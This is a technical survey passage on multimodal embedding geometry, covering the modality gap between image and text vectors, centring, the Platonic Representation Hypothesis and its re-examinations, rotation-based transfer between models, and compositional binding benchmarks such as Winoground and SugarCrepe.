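Real embeddings resemble this toy example. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, examined 23 combinations of dataset and encoder, using versions of CLIP and SigLIP. A single direction accounted for 94.4 to 99.9 per cent of the squared distance between the average image and text embeddings, much as the third number does here.

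### Mixed collections

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search*, tested the problem by replacing some of the texts in a collection with screenshots of the same words. A model unaffected by the medium would do equally well whatever the proportion of screenshots. On a ranking score from 0 to 1, CLIP got 0.22 when every document was text and 0.36 when every document was a screenshot. With 99 per cent screenshots it got 0.02, because the few remaining texts ranked at the top whether or not they were relevant. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's score for each screenshot with zero, the results followed almost the same curve.

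*Generalized Contrastive Learning for Universal Multimodal Retrieval* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which CLIP searched for the photograph matching a caption. When it searched only photographs, the right one was among its first five results for 61 per cent of captions. When it searched a larger database shared by many tasks and media, the right one was never among the first 50. The larger size would lower the figure somewhat, but hardly to zero.

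Centring takes little computation. Li and colleagues estimated the averages from about 10,000 examples of each kind, with a separate average for queries, which are shorter than documents. On four collections that mixed texts, pictures and documents with both, centring raised a SigLIP model's average score from 0.41 to 0.67. CLIP-type models with centring mostly outperformed a multimodal language model adapted for embedding that needed 75 times as much computation.

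Centring only partly removes the mismatch between image and text embeddings. Sharma and Saxena still found differences between the two distributions in 21 of their 23 combinations after centring. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) also attributes most of the gap to the difference in averages, but not all of the mismatch.

A stricter test is to train a program on centred text vectors and then give it centred vectors from another medium. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *TextME* for images, video, sound, 3D shapes, X-rays and molecules. They used only written descriptions to train networks that map each encoder's vectors into the space of a text embedding model. Across their tests, the mapped vectors kept 89.2 per cent of the original encoders' performance at classification and 65.3 per cent at retrieval. Centred vectors from text and other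 media are interchangeable enough to pick a category, but swapping them loses detail needed to find a particular item.

### Why the regions separate

Part of the gap exists before training, when the encoders have random weights. A deep network with random weights gives nearly the same vector for every input. Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the outputs of one untrained image network. Different random weights produce a different narrow cone of vectors, so CLIP's two encoders start with their outputs in different parts of the space.

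Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP-style models from scratch to test how much the vectors' starting positions matter. In the first, the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector was 1.19 before training and 1.30 after. In the second, they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, which cut the initial distance to 0.04, and training increased it to 0.75. The starting positions made the gap larger, but they were not its only cause.

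Liang and colleagues suspected that the contrastive loss contributed to the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors. To test this, they moved the two sets of vectors towards each other and recalculated the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, the original gap gave the lowest loss, but at higher temperatures, closing the gap lowered the loss. When they trained CLIP further at a temperature of 0.1 or 1, the gap shrank greatly or disappeared.

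Mager, Nassar and Hansen removed the difference between media in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (July 2026) by using only pictures of handwritten digits. They made two randomly altered copies of each picture, with different rotation, cropping and noise, and gave one copy to each of two encoders, which had the same design and initial weights but trained separately. At a temperature of 0.01, the two encoders' average vectors were 0.75 apart, and a simple classifier could tell every time which encoder had produced a vector. The distance fell to 0.07 at a temperature of 0.09 and stayed near that at higher temperatures, where the classifier did no better than guessing. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) had already reported a gap after removing differences in data and starting position, and proposed calling it the contrastive gap.

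Mager and colleagues trace the effect to mistakes that the encoders cannot avoid. Suppose a photograph has two candidate captions and the wrong one scores 0.1 higher than the right one. At a temperature of 0.01, the loss for that photograph is about 10. If the encoders squeeze all their scores together so that the wrong caption leads by only 0.01, the loss falls to 1.3, although the ranking is still wrong. Squeezing also raises the loss for correctly ranked photographs. If the right caption led by 0.1, the loss rises from almost 0 to 0.31. With one mistake in every ten photographs, the average loss still falls from 1.0 to 0.41. One way to squeeze the scores is to gather the captions into a tight cluster far from the photographs, so that each photograph is about equally far from all of them.

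Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap between image and text vectors to the data. A photograph contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder cannot determine which details the caption will include, so the two vectors can match only to a limited degree. Training can then reduce the loss further only by lowering the scores of mismatched pairs. Each of those pairs consists of one image and one text, so lowering their scores pushes image and text vectors apart.

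Researchers tested the idea on artificial pictures of digits that varied in thickness, size, colour and other properties. Every caption named the digit, but some mentioned more of the other properties than others. The more properties the captions named, the smaller the gap between image and text embeddings was after training. With complete captions, training closed even a large initial gap. The same pattern appeared in CLIP models trained on 12 million web images with full, half or quarter captions.

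Unequal information can't be necessary for the gap, since the two encoders in Mager and colleagues' experiment received the same kind of picture. But the two copies of each digit differed in ways that neither encoder could predict from its own copy. A broader version of Schrodi and colleagues' explanation, in which the gap comes from anything that prevents a perfect match, would fit both experiments.

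Yi, Douady and Chen (2025) argue in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that the loss does not favour a gap. They prove that with an unlimited batch and encoders able to place vectors anywhere, the loss is lowest when every image vector exactly matches its text vector. They also prove that the gap closes when images and texts must each stay within a cone, wherever the cones start. The gap remains only if images and texts each collapse into a flat slice of the space and the two slices are tilted against each other, and its size is then the smallest angle between the slices. CLIP's vectors leave some available directions unused, as this explanation requires.

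The proof conflicts with the experiments less than it seems to. Mager and colleagues also calculate that perfect encoders would have no gap, and in a small simulation by Liang and colleagues, the pressure to keep a gap disappeared once every image was closest to its own text. The dispute is over which imperfection matters most in practice. The digit experiment is strong evidence that the combination of a low temperature and imperfect matches matters most, because it held nearly everything else equal.

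### What happens when the gap closes

Mager and colleagues' remedy is a modified loss, xNCE, that changes which wrong partners each vector is compared with. Before filling in the grid of scores, xNCE swaps the image and text vectors of some pairs. The diagonal still compares each photograph with its own caption, but if xNCE swaps half of the pairs, about half of the other cells compare two photographs or two captions. Photographs and captions drifting apart then no longer lowers the loss, because wrong partners from the same medium would still have high scores.

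They trained CLIP further on captioned photographs with the ordinary loss and with xNCE, and also tried raising the temperature.

| Training | Distance between averages | Recall@1, caption to photo | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary loss, learned temperature | 0.88 | 75.52 | 51.9 |
| xNCE, 1 per cent of pairs swapped | 0.12 | 75.48 | 54.0 |
| xNCE, half of pairs swapped | 0.05 | 75.35 | 46.3 |
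| ordinary loss, temperature raised to 0.7 | 0.02 | 47.90 | 15.5 |

A small amount of swapping removed most of the gap, left search unchanged and improved classification by about 2 points. Closing the gap further made classification worse. A high temperature closed the gap almost completely but ruined both search and classification, so the low temperature that produces the gap also makes the model good at telling similar items apart.

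Other evidence on the gap is similarly mixed. Schrodi and colleagues found that, among 98 CLIP-type models, those with larger gaps did slightly better at search and classification. After they controlled for model and dataset size, however, smaller gaps went with better performance. Liang and colleagues changed the gap by shifting CLIP's vectors. A smaller gap raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent, while a larger one raised accuracy on a set of ten everyday categories from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) cites earlier work in which closing the gap helped image-text search in particular, while classification depended more on how evenly the vectors spread out. That is nearly the reverse of the xNCE result.

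Sharma and Saxena show that researchers have used "removing the gap" for several different operations and tested them on different tasks, which explains much of the disagreement. They compared four of these operations on the same kinds of encoder. The table shows how much each operation changed classification accuracy, average recall for search among items of the other medium, and a ranking score for mixed search, all in points out of 100.

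| Operation | Classification | Ordinary image-text search | Mixed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtract each medium's average along the main direction | −2.1 | −6.9 | +13.2 |
| delete the main direction from every vector | −2.1 | −7.1 | +13.5 |
| delete it, then rescale every vector to length 1 | −9.1 | −14.3 | +12.2 |
| subtract each medium's whole average (centring) | +2.5 | −1.4 | +16.9 |

All four operations help mixed search but harm ordinary search at least slightly. In the toy example, deleting the third number would be harmless because it is the same for every photograph. In real models it varies between photographs. For example, if two photographs are at (0.8, 0, −0.6) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), the first is closer to the text "dog". Deleting the third number and rescaling turns both into (1, 0, 0), which removes that difference.

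In classification, the labels lie at different points along the main direction, so shifting an image along it favours some labels over others. Subtracting the fixed offset changed 27 per cent of the answers. It turned 7.8 per cent of them from right to wrong and 5.8 per cent from wrong to right.

### The gap in models with one backbone

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaos in the Text* that embedding models built from a multimodal language model still favour text, even though they process pictures and words with the same weights. They took six collections of charts, slides and other document pages stored as images, and had a language model write a detailed description and a short summary of each page. The description served as a text version of the page, and the summary was combined with the image to make a mixed version. The table shows ranking scores out of 100, averaged over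 the six collections. The first column is for each original collection of page images, and the second is for one large pool that merges all six in mixed formats.

| Model | Page images only | Merged pool, mixed formats |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.1 | 9.2 |
| CLIP with centring | 47.9 | 36.0 |
| jina-embeddings-v5-omni-small | 77.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B | 77.6 | 40.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 83.5 | 47.2 |
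| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B after Trident training | 80.5 | 73.9 |

The merged pool is larger, so some decline is unavoidable, but two other tests show that size is not the whole explanation. When Sun and colleagues gradually replaced page images with text descriptions, keeping the number of documents constant, scores fell and then recovered as the collection approached all text. When they added irrelevant documents to a collection of images, text passages lowered scores far more than the same number of images did.

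Sharing weights doesn't solve the problem because the usual loss does not penalize it. If all the candidates for a query are images, adding the same amount to every image's score multiplies every term in the loss by the same factor, which cancels. A model can therefore learn to rank images well against other images, and texts well against other texts, while scoring all texts higher than all images. A similar offset could remain after training on Gemini Embedding 2's single-task batches, unless the task itself mixes media.

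Sun and colleagues' training method, Trident, puts the text, image and combined versions of a document into the same comparison and treats all three as right answers. The loss is lowest when the three share the probability equally, so it penalises a model for relying on the text version. Lee and colleagues use a related loss, in which the wrong answers include images, texts and combinations of the two. It raised the share of right photographs among the first 50 results in their shared database from 2.7 to 38.9 per cent for one model, but only from 0 to 3.3 per cent for CLIP.

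In models that take in images and generate output, the evidence is more mixed. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) argues that attaching a separate image encoder to a language model leaves a gap between images and text at the first layer, and that a single vocabulary for all media removes it. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that in models with an attached encoder, the image vectors change little from layer to layer while the text vectors change continuously. But *TorchUMM* (2026), which compares models that generate both text and images, found the closest match between paired texts and images in OmniGen2, the least unified design it tested. A shared architecture evidently doesn't guarantee that a model arranges images and text in the same way.

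### One space or two

Images and text do not share one space in the ordinary sense of the analogy. Centring the embeddings or using a different training method makes text-image scores roughly comparable with text-text scores, but the standard procedure includes neither.

The structure view allows images and text to occupy separate regions, so the success of centring is consistent with it. Schrodi and colleagues' comparison of neighbours is harder to reconcile with this view. For each category in several datasets, they ranked the other categories by closeness, once using image vectors and once using text vectors, and counted how many pairs of neighbours appeared in opposite order. In most cases about half did, as would be expected by chance. CLIP did better on one set of ten everyday categories, with 34 per cent in opposite order. The measure gives remote neighbours as much weight as close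 ones, so whether a frog is closer to a lorry or a ship matters as much as whether a cat is closer to a dog or a lorry. The test is therefore harsh, but the results still count against the claim that the two arrangements match.

The evidence fits well with the sceptical prediction that vectors line up only as far as training rewards it. CLIP's training never compares two captions, and the image and text vectors move closer together once developers add such comparisons. But the gap isn't good evidence of a divide between words and things, because the two encoders trained on digits separated in the same way with no words involved.

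The use view best explains why the same offset is harmless in one task and harmful in another. Sharma and Saxena found that position along the main direction separates images from texts perfectly. In a mixed search over images and captions, this separation causes errors because it ranks irrelevant captions above the right photograph. For a program that sorts a folder into pictures and captions, that position would be the most useful number in the vector.

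## Whether models trained apart arrange things alike

CLIP's success at matching photographs with captions is weak evidence that pictures and language share a structure, because CLIP was trained to make those matches. Models that were never trained on captioned pictures provide a better test. If a language model trained only on text and an image model trained only on pictures arrange the same things in similar ways, then training on pairs just aligns two arrangements that were already similar.

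### Counting shared neighbours

A program can't directly compare the vectors of two separately trained models, because the vectors may have different lengths and the first number in one doesn't correspond to the first number in the other. But it can compare which items lie near each other in each model's space. The mutual nearest-neighbour score does this for a collection of captioned photographs. For each photograph, the program finds the k nearest photographs in the image model's space, and for its caption, the k nearest captions in the language model's space. The score for that pair is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, and the overall score is the average over all pairs.

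Here is an invented collection of five pairs, with k = 2:

| Pair | Nearest photographs | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppy | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| cat | puppy, wolf | puppy, car | 0.5 |
| wolf | puppy, bicycle | puppy, cat | 0.5 |
| bicycle | car, wolf | car, cat | 0.5 |
| car | bicycle, cat | bicycle, cat | 1 |

The average is 0.7. The score ignores order, so the puppy scores 1 even though its two lists are in different orders. Two random lists would share k/(n − 1) of their entries on average, where k is the number of neighbours in each list and n is the number of pairs. Here that is 2/4 = 0.5, so 0.7 is only a little better than chance. With 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, chance is about 0.01. The pairing of photographs and captions serves only to compare the lists, and neither model learns from the pairing.

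### The 2024 measurement

Huh and colleagues compared three families of language models with several kinds of image model, including DINOv2, which Meta trained on pictures without labels or captions. They used 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia and looked at each item's ten nearest neighbours. Because they didn't know in advance which layers would match, they scored every pairing of an image layer with a text layer and kept the highest score.

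The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP's image encoder, which had trained on captions, matched them best, but the match weakened after further training on ImageNet labels. Longer, more detailed captions also improved the match.

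The highest score was 0.16, so about 1.6 of the ten neighbours matched on average, compared with 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" includes a small test with colours, for which the right arrangement is known. One layout placed colours according to which ones occur close together in photographs, and another according to how language models represent colour words. Both roughly matched a standard chart of how people perceive colours.

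### From a thousand pairs to 15 million

A photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a small collection may not resemble it much, because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours of the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs in larger collections, first of 1 million Wikipedia pairs and then of 15 million pairs from the web. In the collection of 1 million, the average cosine between a photograph and its nearest neighbour rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and between a caption and its nearest neighbour from 0.50 to 0.76.

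The image and language models agreed much less when closer neighbours were available. For DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters, the score at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, or from more than one shared neighbour per photograph to one for every 12 photographs. With only the single nearest neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the remaining matches in the researchers' examples were near-duplicates they had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

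The score does not fall this way for two language models or two image models, which still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. Koepke and colleagues conclude that pictures and text lead models to organise details differently. For a photograph of a car, for example, the nearest neighbour may reasonably be another car in the same pose for the image model, and a caption naming the same make for the language model.

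As the collection grew, the score stayed stable if the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection's size. In the collection of 1 million pairs, better language models agreed more with DINOv2 when the score used 1 per cent of the collection as neighbours, but no longer did when it used ten neighbours.

Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models, including many newer ones. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models did not follow the older models' trend, and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The trend partly continued on measures of next-word prediction and common sense.

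### Shuffling the captions

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić kept the collection at 1,024 pairs and asked how high models with nothing in common would score. They found two ways larger models get higher scores by chance.

A model's width, the length of its vectors, can inflate some measures of similarity between models. These measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among all the items. The best known is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which runs from 0 to 1. When the vectors have many more numbers than there are items, random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. Two unrelated models then have almost the same table of similarities, with 1 for each item against itself and about 0 everywhere else, so their CKA is high. The neighbour score is much less affected, since its chance level depends on the number of neighbours and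 items.

The other is depth. Comparing each of 12 image layers with each of 12 text layers gives 144 scores, while comparing 40 with 80 gives 3,200. Even if every score is due to chance, the highest of 3,200 tends to be higher than the highest of 144.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their photographs, and repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of the best layers. They did this many times and took the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded as a threshold. The corrected score is

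(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or 0 if the observed score is below the threshold. Suppose a wide model has a CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35. Its corrected score is 0.05/0.65, or 0.08. A neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 would hardly change, at 0.14.

Across 204 pairs of language and image models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's strength and its CKA with image models from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Width and depth therefore largely explain why agreement on overall geometry grew with model size, but not why agreement on neighbours did.

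The agreement on neighbours did not extend to distances. When Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that depends mainly on the distances between close items, no agreement remained after the correction. Two models might both list the wolf among the puppy's neighbours, while one puts it very close and the other much further away. Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the whole geometry.

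### Neighbours or categories

One re-examination found that agreement on close neighbours disappears, and the other found that it survives. Koepke and colleagues explain this apparent contradiction by the size of the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 per cent, and 1 per cent of a varied collection can be a whole category. If a collection holds 11 pictures of birds and 1,013 of other things, the ten nearest neighbours of a robin will be the other ten birds in any reasonable model. On this reading, the local agreement that survived the shuffling test is agreement on broad categories. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also treats the neighbour score as one of the weaker criteria of agreement between models.

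Koepke and colleagues tested this reading on ImageNet photographs, using captions of up to 500 words written by a Gemini model. They ranked the distances between items in each model and correlated the rankings. When they averaged each category into a single point, image and language models correlated at 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. For individual photographs, agreement between image and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between image models. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't fully explain the gap.

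Among photographs of the same category, image and language models agreed 77 to 85 per cent as much as image models agreed with each other. If image and language models shared only categories, their agreement here should have been low. They apparently also agree somewhat within categories, though too little to produce the same nearest neighbours in a large collection.

### The quality of the captions

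Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute part of the disappointing trend to Wikipedia's short, noisy captions. They tested 21 language models against DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. A language model's score on a general knowledge test correlated with its agreement with DINOv3 at 0.46 on the Wikipedia pairs and 0.66 on DOCCI's long, careful descriptions. The correlation was still 0.59 after a language model cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the descriptions seems to matter more than their length. But each comparison used ten neighbours among 1,024 pairs, so the trend may be one in agreement on broad categories.

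Image-only and text-only models reached more than 0.3 when compared with each other on the photographs with good captions, while two models of the same medium scored about 0.5. CLIP's image and text embeddings agreed less than those of the separately trained models, even though CLIP had trained on captioned photographs. CLIP's loss compares photographs only with captions, so it does not directly reward arranging the photographs relative to one another as their captions are arranged.

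The number of captions matters as well as their quality. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) measured how well a linear formula could predict one model's vectors from the other's. Averaging the vectors of several captions for the same image improved the predictions, up to about ten captions. Averaging captions from other images did not help. Turning the photographs grey had no notable effect, but removing the main objects or scrambling the words of the captions made predictions worse. This suggests that the agreement depends on content and not on superficial features of the images.

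*Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (Kutlu, 2026) estimated how well models would agree if each scene had unlimited captions. Correcting for the limited number of captions changed the ranking of the models. With one caption per scene, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters agreed better with DINOv2 than any of the 7-billion-parameter language models did. After the correction, it fell behind the Pythia family of language models on video clips. Some models give more consistent vectors to different descriptions of the same scene, so a trend in agreement with model size can partly reflect how consistently the models handle paraphrases, which is separate from how well they agree about the scene.

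### Matching two collections without pairs

The neighbour score shows that two arrangements are similar, but not that they can be lined up without known pairs. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) started with image vectors and text vectors from separately trained models, with no information about which belonged together.

Their program first sorts each pile into 30 clusters. It then looks for the matching between image and text clusters that makes the similarities among the image clusters most like those among the text clusters. From this rough match, it guesses pairs of individual items and computes the rotation that brings them closest together. It uses the rotated vectors to guess better pairs, computes a new rotation, and repeats the process 100 times.

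On photographs of everyday scenes, an average of 15.4 per cent of the captions were closer to a photograph than its own caption was. Random matching would give 50 per cent, and CLIP gets 0.06. In a list of 1,000 captions, the right one would come about 154th on average, which is far better than chance but useless for finding a particular picture. The rotation also let the program sort photographs into ten everyday categories with 47.4 per cent accuracy, against 10 per cent for guessing. When the photographs and captions came from different datasets, so that there were no true pairs, the 15.4 per cent rose to 23.6.

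This is the best evidence that a shared space can be found, at least roughly, without paired training. It also supports the coarse reading, since Schnaus and colleagues found that large clusters matched more consistently than close neighbourhoods. But the texts described scenes, while much of the writing on the web describes nothing visible. There is also no reliable way yet to tell from the unpaired vectors alone whether the two spaces are similar enough to match.

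### Carrying a word into another model

Two models could arrange things alike but use their arrangements differently, so Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the effects of changing models' vectors. For each word, they first found the change at a given layer that would most increase a language model's tendency to produce that word.

They used a technique called the Jacobian lens. Calculus gives the effect of a tiny change in each number at a middle layer on each number at the last layer. Averaging these effects over many passages of text gives a grid of numbers, J. Each word also has an output vector u, which the model uses to score that word as a possible next word. The word's direction at the middle layer is then

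v = Jᵀu

where Jᵀ is the grid with its rows and columns swapped. A small push in direction v raises the word's score more than a push of the same size in any other direction.

Two models have different coordinates, so the same word has a different direction in each. Suppose that "dog" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) in model A, while in model B they are (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). A quarter turn takes each of A's vectors to B's. If "elephant" is (0.6, 0.8) in A, the same turn predicts (−0.8, 0.6) in B, although only "dog" and "cat" were used to find it. Real models never match exactly, so Murphy and Brostow computed the rotation that brings the two models' vectors for the words used in fitting closest together overall. A rotation keeps all lengths and angles, so it can't stretch one arrangement to fit another.

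Researchers used 1,446 words to fit a rotation from the vector space of Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, to that of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. The words did not include "dog" or "elephant". They subtracted Llama's direction for "dog" from its direction for "elephant", rotated the result, and added it to the vectors that Qwen3-VL's image encoder had produced for a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the photograph showed an elephant.

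To check whether the change affected a particular part of the picture, they put two photographs of the same kind of object side by side and changed only one half. The table gives the share of tests in which Qwen3-VL named the new object only in that half, for 24 pairs of objects and directions from four language models.

| Change to one half of the picture | New object named in that half alone |
|---|---|
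| none | 0.05% |
| direction moved by a rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0% |
| direction moved by the fitted rotation | 92% |
| Qwen3-VL's own direction | 100% |
| a real photograph of the new object | 90% |

The change also affected answers to questions that didn't mention the object, such as whether it was alive or had wheels. These answers matched the new object 74 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 21 per cent when the researchers wrote the new word in the prompt instead.

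Other controls show how much of this depends on the shared arrangement. When the researchers replaced the language model's directions with GloVe vectors, which reflect only how often words occur near each other, the answers on whole photographs still changed in 51 per cent of tests. The full method changed them in 87 per cent, or 74 per cent when limited to 300 dimensions, the same number as GloVe. Word statistics therefore account for a good part of the effect. When the researchers added a direction such as "elephant" minus "dog" to pictures with no dog, Qwen3-VL still named the new object in 38 per cent of cases, and in 32 per cent when the picture was blank, so part of the effect must come from overwriting the answer regardless of the picture.

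### Classifiers trained without text

Qwen3-VL was trained on pictures with text, so its image encoder may have learned its arrangement from language. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the experiment with 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without processing any text. They fitted a rotation on the names of nearly 600 categories, excluding close relatives of the 120 categories they used to test it.

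After rotation, a language model's direction for a category name multiplied the classifier's odds of that category relative to the others by about 20 on average. A classifier's rotated direction had a similar effect on the language model's use of the name. The effect had the expected sign in all 437 combinations of classifier and language model, and rotations fitted on shuffled names had almost no effect.

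On a logarithmic scale, the rotated directions had only 20 to 23 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions. Related categories shared equally in two-thirds of the rise in the classifier's score. The intended category rose more than all its close relatives in 47 per cent of tests, compared with 29 per cent by chance. The rotation is therefore much better at moving a classifier towards dogs in general than towards one breed.

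These classifiers were trained without text, but on categories that people had chosen and named. ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are a stricter test because they learned from pictures without labels. After the researchers added a simple classifier to them, their internal vectors agreed with those of the language models, but their category directions agreed less than those of the same networks with randomly reset layers. In the image models, the agreement in directions seems to depend on training towards named categories.

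It isn't clear why a rotation is enough. Murphy and Brostow show that the steps that rescale vectors inside these networks fix the angles within each model, but that doesn't explain why two models would have similar angles. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026), Balestriero and LeCun argue that separately trained models differ by at most a rotation if their training pairs relate the same states of the world. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes a proof of this kind.

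### What would separate the results

The results conflict less than they seem to. The rotation experiment used common words and broad categories, where Koepke and colleagues also found agreement. Changing a dog into an elephant doesn't require models to agree on which of a million dogs is nearest to a given one. The rotation experiment conflicts more with the results of Gröger and colleagues, who found no agreement on distances. A rotation preserves distances, so it could not transfer anything useful unless the distances agreed to some extent. But Gröger and colleagues measured distances for photographs and captions, while the rotation experiment compared directions for words, and the transfer to classifiers was only partial, which leaves room for large differences in distance.

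A test to separate the three accounts would use a text-only language model and an image model trained without text or labels. Researchers would fit both a rotation and a linear map that can stretch the space between the two models' spaces, using some kinds of object but no dogs. They would then match new photographs of dogs to detailed captions, averaging several captions per photograph to reduce the noise that Kutlu describes. The matching would start with telling a dog from a lorry, then move to telling a spaniel from a terrier, and then to telling apart two terriers in different poses, among thousands of candidates and then millions. Matching two image models in the same way would show how well the method can do.

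If the models share only coarse categories, matching should work for dogs and lorries but fail for the two terriers, however strong the language model is. If they share neighbours but not distances, the stretching map should do clearly better than the rotation. If a rotation relates the two spaces, it should do nearly as well as the stretching map at every step, and adding a rotated difference between "spaniel" and "terrier" should change the output of a classifier built on the image model. Under the original hypothesis, the hardest matches should improve as both models get stronger. The closest existing results, on matching without pairs and transfer to classifiers, favour the coarse account, but neither tested such fine distinctions with an image model trained without labels.

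## Whether the score registers who has which property

A photograph of a red car beside a blue dog contains the same colours and objects as a photograph of a blue car beside a red dog, but pairs them differently. Researchers call the ability to represent such pairings binding. The structure view's riskiest prediction is that a good enough embedding model will have this ability. Binding is also a fair test, because telling these two photographs apart takes no knowledge of terrier breeds or rare objects.

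### A score made of ingredients

Suppose a text encoder built a caption's vector by adding up one vector for each word. The caption's score against a photograph would then be the sum of its words' scores. Here are some invented numbers for the photograph of the red car and the blue dog:

| Caption | Word scores, added up | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "a red car and a blue dog" | 0.07 + 0.09 + 0.05 + 0.08 | 0.29 |
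| "a blue car and a red dog" | 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.07 + 0.08 | 0.29 |
| "a green car and a white dog" | 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.02 + 0.08 | 0.20 |

The true caption and the swapped one always get the same score, because both scores are sums of the same four terms. Dividing by the vectors' lengths keeps the scores equal, since the two caption vectors are identical. Such a score would still work well in an ordinary search, because few photographs in a large collection contain a car, a dog, something red and something blue.

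A model can't match properties to objects just by reacting to word order. If the true caption is "a red car and a blue dog," then "a blue dog and a red car" means the same thing and "a blue car and a red dog" does not. All three contain the same words, and only grammar distinguishes the two reorderings. *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) points out that a good text encoder has to place the first reordering close to the true caption and the second far from it.

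### Tests with swapped words

For *Winoground*, Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) had four experts write 400 puzzles, each with two photographs and two captions made of the same words. One pair of captions is "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model earns the text score on a puzzle if it picks the right caption for both photographs, and the image score if it picks the right photograph for both captions. It earns the group score if it does both, so each correct pairing must score higher than both wrong ones. A model that assigns scores at random would earn the group score on one puzzle in six, on average.

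| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| Random scores | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |

VinVL processes the picture and the caption together, as a reranker does in text search. It had the best group score of any model tested but still did poorly, so separate embedding was not the only reason models failed in 2022. CLIP got a group score of 0 on puzzles whose two photographs came from the same photo series. Thrush and colleagues infer that the models preferred one photograph there whatever the caption said.

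Some of the puzzles test more than binding. One caption, for a zebra, reads "it starts with Z and ends with A". *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5 per cent of the puzzles need complex reasoning and 12.5 per cent have unusual wording.

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ARO benchmark, which is much larger and simpler. In one test, a model had to choose between a true caption, such as one that mentions a crouched cat and an open door, and a false one that swaps the two adjectives. CLIP was right in 62 per cent of 28,748 such cases, where guessing gets 50. Another 23,937 cases swapped the two sides of a relation, turning "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". On these, CLIP averaged 56 per cent for spatial relations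 and 61 per cent for verbs.

They also showed why ordinary search tests had missed the problem. When they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections, most models found the matching photographs almost as well as before. Cutting each photograph into nine squares and rearranging them also did little harm. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, found a similar pattern with 190 queries over about a million video frames. Reducing a query to its keywords changed the results a good deal, but shuffling those keywords changed them comparatively little further. Adding a full stop to the end of a query also changed the results somewhat.

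Many of ARO's wrong captions were absurd or ungrammatical because programs had written them by moving words around. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two text-only models on ARO and similar benchmarks, one that judged whether a sentence was plausible and one that checked its grammar. These models beat 17 versions of CLIP on nine of ten tasks.

For SugarCrepe, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, sensible wrong captions and removed by hand any that happened to be true. They then balanced the set so that models shown only the captions would prefer the wrong one as often as the right one. The benchmark has 7,512 items, each with a picture, a right caption and a wrong one that replaces, adds or swaps something, so random guessing scores 50 per cent.

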